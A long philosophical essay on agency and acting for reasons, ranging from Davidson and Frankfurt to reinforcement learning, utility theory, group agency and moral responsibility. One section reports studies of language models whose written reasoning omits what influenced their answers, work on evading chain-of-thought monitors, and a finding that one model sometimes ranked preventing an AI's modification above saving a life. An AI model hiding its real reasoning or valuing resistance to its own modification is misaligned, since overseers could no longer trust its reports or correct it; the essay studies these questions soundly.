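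Hornsby (2004) argues in *Agency and Actions* that adding further mental states doesn't help, because the theory explains why an event occurred, whereas we want to explain why a person did something. She describes a woman who decides that she shouldn't take a chocolate and keeps her arm still, and a man who lets the telephone ring because he doesn't want to be disturbed. Both do something intentionally, but there is no bodily movement for their desires to cause. Someone may also spoil a show out of revenge by drugging the star or by failing to turn up, and we give the same explanation in both cases.

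Randolph Clarke has replied that someone who intentionally leaves something undone usually has an intention not to do it, and that this intention has effects. Without that intention, the man by the telephone might have picked up. Clarke's reply seems to save the claim that reasons are causes, though not the definition of actions as bodily movements, which causal theorists can give up.

### The climber who lost his grip

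Davidson himself described the case that has caused the theory the most trouble. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally, and arguably he did nothing at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

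Cases in which someone does act, but the intended result comes about by luck, are easier to explain. Suppose a man sets out to murder his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He intended to kill his uncle but didn't do so intentionally, because events didn't follow his plan. This explanation doesn't apply to the climber, who hadn't begun to carry out a plan.

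Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed that in a real action, the movement is sensitive to what the agent thinks and intends. Someone letting go on purpose would open his hands wider if the rope were sticky, and would reach for the clip if he remembered that the rope was also clipped to his belt. The frightened climber's hands would open in the same way whatever he believed about the rope, so his letting go does not meet this condition.

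But suppose an accident has cut the nerves to a man's arm, and a scientist reads his intentions from his brain and stimulates his muscles to match. The arm moves just as he intends, and would have moved differently if he had intended something else. Even so, the scientist seems to be the one moving it, since she could refuse at any moment. Bishop therefore added that the chain must not depend on another agent's decisions. If a reliable device replaced the scientist, most people would probably accept that the man was moving his own arm through an artificial nerve.

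With this addition the condition handles both cases, but it now mentions another agent's decisions, so it relies on the notion of agency that the theory was meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists other repairs, which require that the mental state be the immediate cause of the movement, that it have its effect because of its content, or that attention link intention and movement. None has won general agreement, and Davidson doubted that anyone would find a complete analysis. Reasons could still be causes without one. Similarly, we know that a person can see a tree only if it affects her eyes, although it is hard to say exactly which ways of affecting them count as seeing.

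### Whether the cat and the child have reasons

*Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) compares a hungry cat with a hungry child. The cat begins to stalk a pigeon, notices a large dog approaching, and retreats to lie in the sun and watch. The child reaches for an apple and sees her friend frown. She thinks it would be wrong to take the apple because it is her friend's, and after a little more thought she leaves it. O'Brien supposes that the cat simply finds the dog threatening and draws back, without judging that stalking the pigeon would now be a mistake or seeing that it has two options. The child judges that taking the apple would be a mistake and sees that she has two options. She also thinks of herself as someone others could criticise.

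Whether the cat acts for reasons depends on which of these abilities we require. If a reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, the cat seems to have a reason to stalk the pigeon. But if acting for a reason requires recognising it as a reason, only the child acts for reasons. O'Brien prefers a broad category of intentional agents that includes both the cat and the child, and tentatively suggests that its members share a first-person point of view. On this view, there is something it is like to be the cat, and how things feel to it guides what it does.

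If Davidson was right that beliefs require language, the cat has no beliefs and therefore no reasons. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that having beliefs requires the concept of a belief. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, and Davidson took surprise to involve realising that one's earlier belief was false. He then argued that only a creature that communicates in language could grasp the contrast between what it believes and what is true.

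The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is from having a belief to having the concept of belief. Psychologists have tested whether children have that concept by showing them a story in which someone puts a toy away and another person moves it while she is out. Most three-year-olds expect her to look where the toy now is, while most five-year-olds and many four-year-olds expect her to look where she left it. Yet nobody doubts that three-year-olds have beliefs about toys. Davidson's defenders could say that a three-year-old who talks has the concept in some simpler form. But if a child can have that simpler concept and still fail the test, an animal might have it too.

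Experiments also provide evidence that animals without language have something like reasons. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, with no lever present. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no pellets, those that had been ill pressed less than the others. Pressing had never made them ill, so a mere habit would have persisted. The natural explanation is that these rats expected pressing to produce pellets and no longer wanted them. Adams later found that rats given much more training kept pressing even after pellets had been paired with illness, so the same movement can come from a goal or a habit.

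In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong writes that the view that acting for reasons requires language once prevailed but has recently come under serious attack. The rats' behavior suggests that the simplest way of acting for a reason does not require language. A cat that tries the window after finding the kitchen door shut probably acts for a reason in this way too. *E. coli* and the thermostat do not, since nothing in them seems to combine information about means with a separate desire for an end.

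Companies are harder to classify because their members may have different reasons. If three directors vote to close a factory, one to save money, one because the building is unsafe, and one to please the bank, the company has made a decision, but none of these is necessarily the company's reason. The company more clearly has a reason of its own if its procedures require the board to settle the grounds first and then decide on that basis.

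### Endorsing one's motives

The child who leaves the apple has a motive and asks whether to act on it, a capacity Harry Frankfurt thought distinctive of persons. In his 1971 paper, he compared two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Frankfurt called this second want a second-order volition. The other addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and Frankfurt called him a wanton. He thought that animals and very young children were wantons too.

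Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires. A man may want a cigarette, want not to act on that desire, and also wish he were less strict with himself. Moving up a level doesn't show which of these desires represents his own point of view, and stopping at any level looks arbitrary. Watson proposed that the important conflict is between what people want and what they value. A losing squash player may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good about doing so. His conflict is about the action itself, and he need not have any view about his desires.

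Frankfurt later compared making a commitment, as the unwilling addict does, to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and has no doubt left can stop without being arbitrary, even though she could check again. This explains how the series of desires can end, but not why the last one has authority. Watson's proposal has a gap too, as he later conceded, because people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best.

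Bratman's answer begins with planning. Suppose a woman finds two holiday resorts equally attractive. Once she intends to go to one of them, she can stop deliberating and book a hotel, which would be pointless if she expected to keep changing her mind. Intentions therefore have to be fairly stable. People also have policies about their own motives, such as never treating a craving for a cigarette as a reason to smoke. In Bratman's view, such a policy represents a person's own standpoint because it helps to organize her life over time. This is a better reply to Watson than adding more levels of desire, since it explains the policy's authority by what the policy does. The cat on the windowsill has no such policies, and a four-year-old has at most the beginnings of them.

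David Velleman used similar observations to attack the causal theory. He imagined a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor quarrel, becomes more and more cutting, and realises only afterwards that he had wanted to end the friendship. The man's desires caused his words, but he himself seems to have played no part in ending the friendship. Velleman concluded that the theory leaves out the agent, and that some mental state must play the agent's role. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which a person can't disown while still weighing up what to do.

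Alfred Mele replied that no desire can be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also said that the man did take part in the quarrel, but badly and without understanding what he was doing. That seems right, and it makes Velleman's observation less damaging to the causal theory. The theory explains what it takes to act intentionally at all, and it can leave wholehearted or self-governed action to a further account.

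Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a more basic role. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that self-conscious beings who notice a desire can step back and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle they can endorse, not just another desire. Korsgaard traced such principles to the ways people value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a citizen. An obvious objection is that people catch falling cups without stepping back. Korsgaard can answer that they were able to step back, and in later work she accepts that animals act too, with instinct in place of principles.

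Nomy Arpaly's example in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) is harder to answer. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to report Jim. But when two men ask who is on his raft, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he was weak and did wrong. Arpaly argues that his time with Jim has made him respond to the fact that Jim is a person like himself, although he could never have offered that as a justification. If so, Huck acts for a good reason and against his own considered judgement.

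A follower of Korsgaard could say that Huck does endorse his motive, because he values being Jim's friend. The novel gives this some support, since Jim has just called Huck the best friend he ever had. But Huck can't state this endorsement and would reject it if someone put it to him, so it is hard to say how it differs from simply being moved by friendship. Whether Huck deserves praise is a question about moral agency. As an example of acting for a reason, his case shows that people's explicit judgements can be a poor guide to the reasons they act on.

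### Machines that search ahead

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn to choose outputs that bring rewards. This need not involve anything like Larry's desire and belief. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes these systems from those trained by supervised learning, which adjust their outputs towards examples. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs are useful for. Butlin argues that systems trained this way are therefore agents.

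In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Butlin argues that most reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Concepts as plug & play devices* describes how such a search works. The system represents the states of its environment and how its actions lead from one to another, considers possible sequences of actions, and picks the first step of the sequence predicted to bring the most reward in the long run. Programmers may supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the system may learn it.

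Consider a robot at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to apples, worth 5 points, and the right branch to pears, worth 2. A "model-free" robot stores only a value for each turn, 5 for left and 2 for right, which it has learned by trial and error. After each trip it adjusts the stored value, for example by this rule:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{reward} - V_{\text{old}})$$

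If the designers make apples worthless, the robot still goes left on its next trip. Its stored value then falls from 5 to 2.5, which is still more than 2, so it goes left again. The value falls to 1.25, and on the third trip it goes right. A robot that searches ahead has a map showing that the left branch leads to apples and a separate record of what apples are worth. Once its designers change the record, it goes right on the next trip, much as the moderately trained rats pressed less as soon as they stopped wanting pellets.

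The map and the record of points play the role of Larry's belief and desire, and together they cause the robot's choice. They also seem to cause it in the right way, since the robot would change direction if someone swapped the two branches on the map. Butlin's conclusion is therefore plausible if acting for a reason requires only that Davidson's pair of states cause the action in the right way.

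*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) requires less than Butlin does. It defends the view that systems without a model also have a kind of intentionality, comparable to fast, automatic human thinking. People do act on purpose out of habit, but a driver who turns towards her old office out of habit will usually correct herself once she remembers that her office has moved. The model-free robot has no model that could prompt such a correction. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), by contrast, makes the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions essential to agency of any kind. That is too strict for minimal agency, but it fits the simplest form of acting for reasons quite well.

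Others would require more. Davidson thought that nobody could have a single belief about apples without many others, such as that they grow on trees and that people eat them. The robot's "apples" are only a label on a map. O'Brien worries that causes might simply operate in such a machine without the machine being in control. On O'Brien's account, an intentional agent needs some independence from the desires its designer gave it. O'Brien imagines a computer with an 80% chance of suppressing such a desire and doubts that this would be enough. This doubt seems right, because a robot that ignored its points at random would not gain any control. It would help if the robot could suppress a desire because of other things it knew or wanted, and a system with several goals and a good model could do that. Even then it need not recognise anything as a reason, so it would be closer to the cat than to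 the child.

### Whether language models act on the reasons they state

Language models seem to be in the opposite position. A language model agent booking a train may write that a later train is better because the 7.40 would clash with an appointment, and that cancelling the appointment without asking would be wrong. It appears to search ahead, weigh reasons and even assess its own motives, but a machine that merely reproduced the way people justify themselves would appear to do the same.

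Wong proposes to judge such cases by both behaviour and architecture, meaning the internal organisation that produces the behaviour. Someone who considers only architecture is likely to require the organisation of familiar agents, such as a central nervous system, without any argument that a different one couldn't support agency. Judging by behaviour alone is likely to lead people to see agents everywhere, like the students who saw triangles fighting. Wong also argues that if we found nothing inside a system that could support agency, we would stop attributing agency to it, however well it behaved.

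Wong's doubts about ChatGPT rested partly on its poor results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. That evidence is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported in July 2026 that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. The advice to look inside the model as well holds up better, because good scores don't show whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acts on.

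Many recent models write out their working, or "chain of thought", before they answer. The working becomes part of the text the model reads, so it can influence the answer. Researchers call the working faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. Whether it does is the same question as the one about Larry's haircut and his cream soda, and experimenters can approach it in much the same way, by changing one consideration and seeing whether the answer changes.

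Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the models left out the hint, they tended to write longer reasoning than when they mentioned it, and they often built an elaborate case for the answer.

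In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalisation without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The low figure is encouraging, but the method catches only rationalisations that lead to contradictions. The hint experiment shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could leave out an influence without contradicting itself.

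Researchers can sometimes compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, so its explanation did not match the method it had used.

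People also give false accounts of their reasons. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people interpret their own behaviour instead of observing its causes directly, though they accepted that the interpretations are often correct. So a false account of one's reasons doesn't show that one had none. Huck, for example, had a reason to protect Jim even though his own account of it was false.

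Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't reach its answer without it. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated experiments of this kind with hints that took several steps of calculation to use. The models then generally wrote the steps out, and a reader could see that they were using the hint. Because the writing is then part of how the model arrives at its answer, it is much better evidence that the stated considerations are the ones the model acts on.

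All these models have newer successors, to which the percentages may not apply. The experiments also mainly concern the simpler level of acting for reasons. To show that a language model is a reflective agent, researchers would need evidence that its assessments of its motives control what it does. They could, for example, take a passage in which a model rejects a shortcut as dishonest, rewrite it to approve of the shortcut, and see whether the model then takes the shortcut. If the model behaved the same either way, the passage would have had no more influence on its conduct than Huck's belief that he ought to turn Jim in had on his.

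## Rational agency as consistent choice

Economists and computer scientists can call a system rational without knowing what reasons it acts on, or whether it has any. In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A rational agent, on their definition, chooses the action it can expect to score highest on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knew. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the measure might be the dust it collects in a day minus a penalty for the electricity it uses. Only the expected result matters, so a robot that takes the route most likely to be clear acts rationally even if that route turns out to be blocked.

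Russell and Norvig also rank agents by sophistication, as Adlam and colleagues recount. A thermostat is a "simple reflex agent", which applies a fixed rule to its latest input. A robot taxi that looks for a route that will get it there on time is goal-based, and one that trades off time, cost and comfort is utility-based. Even the thermostat could be rational in Russell and Norvig's sense, if no other rule for its switch would be expected to keep the room closer to a target of 20 degrees. The designer usually supplies the performance measure, so this definition of rationality doesn't require the system to want anything.

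### From preferences to a utility function

Economists usually start from the chooser's preferences. These are complete if, for any two outcomes *x* and *y*, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If preferences over a finite list of outcomes meet both conditions, they form a ranking, and we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that *U(x)* > *U(y)* exactly when the chooser prefers *x* to *y*. These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes in the ranking.

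Choices involving risk require more. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two axioms for lotteries. Continuity requires that if *M* lies between *L* and *N* in the ranking, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. They proved that preferences satisfying all four axioms have a utility function *u* such that

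$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where ≿ means "is at least as good as", and *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are the probabilities that *L* and *M* give to outcome *x<sub>i</sub>*. Each sum is an expected utility. Results of this kind are known as representation theorems, because they show that we can represent the chooser as maximising expected utility.

The proof also shows how to assign the numbers. Suppose a woman's best outcome is a week in Rome, which gets 1, and her worst is a week with flu, which gets 0. If she is indifferent between a week at home and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Rome and a 0.3 chance of flu, then the week at home gets 0.7. Independence allows us to replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with an equivalent lottery between Rome and flu, and she prefers whichever lottery then gives the greater overall chance of Rome. The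 choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes, two utility functions for the same preferences can differ in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers a hat to a scarf, a scarf to an umbrella, and an umbrella to a hat, and will pay £1 to swap an item for one he prefers. If he starts with the umbrella and £10, he can swap it for the scarf, then the hat, then the umbrella again, leaving him with the same umbrella and £7.

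| Trade | He gives up | He receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | umbrella and £1 | scarf | £9 |
| 2 | scarf and £1 | hat | £8 |
| 3 | hat and £1 | umbrella | £7 |

He now has what he started with, minus £3, and the dealer can begin again.

The man could avoid this by looking ahead and refusing to trade. Philosophers have designed money pumps that also work on people with foresight, but these depend on further assumptions about how such people plan. The money-pump argument for completeness is weaker still. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, and an extra £1,000 a year for the Rome job wouldn't settle it. She might swap the better-paid Rome job for the Paris job, and then swap the Paris job for the Rome job without the extra money. But she can prevent this by refusing any offer worse than something she has already given up, and she can follow that rule without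 ranking the two jobs.

### What a utility function leaves out

The theorem takes preferences as given. An outcome gets a higher number because the chooser prefers it, so we can't use the number to explain the preference. A man who prefers going to the barber to staying at home would have the same utility function whether he went for a haircut or for the shop's cream soda. *E. coli* consistently favours more of certain chemicals over less, so we can write down a utility function for it, although it doesn't act for reasons. A four-year-old who wants the red cup rather than the blue, the blue rather than the green, and the green rather than the red isn't choosing consistently, but she may have a reason for each choice.

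Just as any behaviour fits some goal, any behaviour also maximises some utility function. Let *h* be a complete history of what a system does and what happens to it, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system does in } h \text{ what it would actually do} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every system maximises this function. Even the man with the umbrella does so, by paying £3 to get the umbrella back. If outcomes can include the behaviour itself, saying that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour.

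The claim becomes informative when we restrict what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include only the goods and money a person ends up with, nobody who prefers more money to less can be maximising utility by going round the pump. But that restriction is sometimes too strict. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle, but the cycle disappears if we count staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome as different outcomes.

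Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule allows for Maurice's concern about cowardice and probably excludes "having the umbrella again after paying £3". But it requires judging what is worth caring about, so consistency alone can no longer define rationality. A more modest approach for researchers testing a machine is to list the outcomes in advance, describe them without mentioning the machine's choices, and check whether utilities fitted to some of its choices predict others.

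### Why a company needs a procedure

Consistency matters in a different way for companies, because consistent people can form an inconsistent group. Christian List and Philip Pettit made this problem, the discursive dilemma, central to their theory of group agency. Suppose three directors agree that they should close a factory if, and only if, the building is unsafe and repairs would cost too much.

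| | Is the building unsafe? | Would repairs cost too much? | Should we close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board voted on each question separately, perhaps months apart, it would commit the company both to closing the factory and to keeping it open. Nobody could then say what the company's view was or rely on the company to act on it.

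The board could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but then the factory closes even though two of the three directors oppose closing it. If the board votes only on the conclusion, the factory stays open but the company has no agreed view of the reasons. Voting on the premises makes it easier for the company to keep later decisions consistent with earlier ones, but directors can manipulate the result. Ben, for example, could save the factory by pretending to think the building is safe. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure avoids the problem in every case if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To act as one agent, a company must therefore give up one of these conditions, for example by giving some questions priority over others.

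A group's preferences can also be inconsistent when each member's are consistent. If three directors rank three plans ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, so a board could be exploited by a money pump even if none of its members could be.

Philosophers disagree about whether a procedure makes the company an agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts Peter French's view that it does, because a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn individuals' acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in members, and that a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. This is harder to maintain in the factory case, where the company closes the factory under the first procedure although most directors think it should stay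 open. Velasquez could reply that the directors did intend to follow the procedure. They did, but explaining the closure still requires the judgements the board adopted as a body, not only each director's view about closing the factory.

### Whether language models choose consistently

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*²:

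$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1, and the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries at closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

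One difficulty is that the models had no option to indicate indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always picking "A" expressed indifference, which is plausible in this example. But *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reported near-even scores for a Claude Opus model on questions of taste and could not determine whether they reflected indifference or a fixed habit of choosing one position. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reported that high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent.

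Critics also argue that the preferences depend on the wording. The standard question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and an option in which someone is saved doesn't specify what happens to the person in the other option. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the phrasing, labels and language for GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities remained highly correlated. But in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), other researchers found that the choice of prompt switched preferences among numbers, names and cities on or off.

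The surrounding task seems to matter more than the phrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no context.

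Trhlik and colleagues also report that "exchange rates" between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. That figure is harder to interpret than the changes in rank, because they calculated each rate as a ratio of two utilities, and ratios, unlike ranks, depend on where the zero is set. They set it at "no change", which is reasonable, but an outcome with a utility close to zero can then produce enormous shifts.

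Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation for inconsistent choices that resembles Condorcet's paradox. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should kill, it chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all their tests, such inconsistencies were too large to come from one ranking plus random noise, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, at which point the method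 is less reliable.

This need not contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. It is easier to rank a kayak against an asteroid than one joke against another. The statistical test also assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy, whereas the model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise vary, so it could fit some of the smaller inconsistencies. It couldn't fit a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because it always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time.

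Even a model with a very consistent ranking of outcomes may not be motivated by it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred the work they produced when told to make an effort 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes did have some effect, because the models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful.

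Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or had learned in training to do equally good work for any acceptable cause. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict what donation advice they gave and which requests they refused. A ranking fitted to "A or B" answers may therefore affect some of a model's behavior but not the rest.

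## Moral agency: being answerable for what one does

A moral agent is a being that others can reasonably ask to justify what it does, and can reasonably praise, blame or punish for it. If a woman breaks a promise to a friend, the friend may ask her to explain herself, resent what she did and expect an apology. The friend may be just as upset if a cat breaks her vase, but it would be unreasonable to expect an apology from it.

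Moral agents are not responsible for everything they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If he had no reason to expect one, he probably doesn't deserve blame. A toddler who flipped the switch wouldn't deserve blame, whatever she had expected.

Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart explained responsibility by the good that praise and blame can do. They thought an agent is responsible if we can improve its behaviour by giving it a motive. But a cat may learn to stay off the table if its owner claps whenever it jumps up, and that doesn't make it responsible for having jumped up. And punishing an innocent man might deter others if they thought he was guilty. R. Jay Wallace objected that such theories leave out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular person for something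 she has already done.

### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers agree that people are responsible for an act only if they have control over it and know what they are doing. A passenger who falls onto someone's foot because another passenger pushed him lacks control over the fall. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle doesn't know it is the wrong drug. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse when it is the person's own fault, as it would be if the label were correct and the nurse hadn't read it.

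Forgetting is harder to fit into this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work but gets absorbed in thought about a paper he is writing and forgets to stop at the shop. He didn't decide to break his promise or know that he was breaking it, yet he seems to owe an apology.

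One could blame him for something earlier, such as not setting a reminder, but most people who forget an errand did nothing wrong when they left the house. Murray and Vargas suggest instead that the processes that direct attention give people a kind of control, because those processes normally bring a goal to mind when it matters. This seems a better answer, though this kind of control is much less like a conscious decision than the word "control" implies.

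### Resentment and the objective attitude

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. They involve a demand that others treat us with some regard. We make the same demand on behalf of other people when we feel indignation, and on ourselves when we feel guilt.

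Someone who is open to feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards another person takes what Strawson called the participant attitude. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as a case to manage, treat or train. This attitude allows for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or gratitude. Strawson said that we can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, such as when working out how to handle a difficult colleague, but Strawson thought that nobody could live like that all the time.

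The two attitudes help explain why "He was pushed" and "He's only a child" work differently as defences. We still expect regard from the man who was pushed, but we drop our resentment because the injury he caused didn't show a lack of regard. With the child, we suspend or soften the demand for regard itself. Gary Watson later called the first kind of defence an excuse, which concerns a particular act, and the second an exemption, which concerns the one who acted, either temporarily or permanently.

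Strawson used this distinction to answer the worry that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, that is, if past events and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. He argued that determinism wouldn't imply that everyone who injures someone does so by accident, or that everyone is too abnormal for ordinary relationships. Critics reply that determinism might still show that normal people lack some ability that responsibility requires.

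Another objection is that Strawson seems to explain responsibility by our practice of holding people responsible, when the practice ought to depend on whether they are responsible. If the practice came first, a community that blamed toddlers as severely as adults could not be wrong about them. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson’s Ethical Naturalism*, defends him against the charge that his view leads to objectionable relativism. Strawson allowed for plenty of criticism within the practice, and Wallace argues that the practice includes a commitment to fairness. If so, members of that community would have a reason of their own to stop blaming toddlers this way, since they would be demanding something that toddlers can't give.

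Exemption also has a downside for the person who gets it. Strawson wrote that the only civilised way to see a "deranged" person was as something to understand and control. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) describes how disabled philosophers and others increasingly question the assumption that responsibility is a capacity of individuals rather than a matter of relationships and social structures. For example, whether a man with psychosis can explain what he did may depend partly on whether anyone gives him the time. This is a good reason to exempt people only from the particular demands they can't meet, rather than from moral life altogether.

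### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a more exact account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They began with an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones is thinking of doing something that Black wants him to do. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking and will if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. But Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible.

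Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the act, which must be the agent's own and responsive to reasons. A hypnotised man would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it, so he isn't responsible. Jones acts from ordinary deliberation, which could have responded to reasons if Black had not been there.

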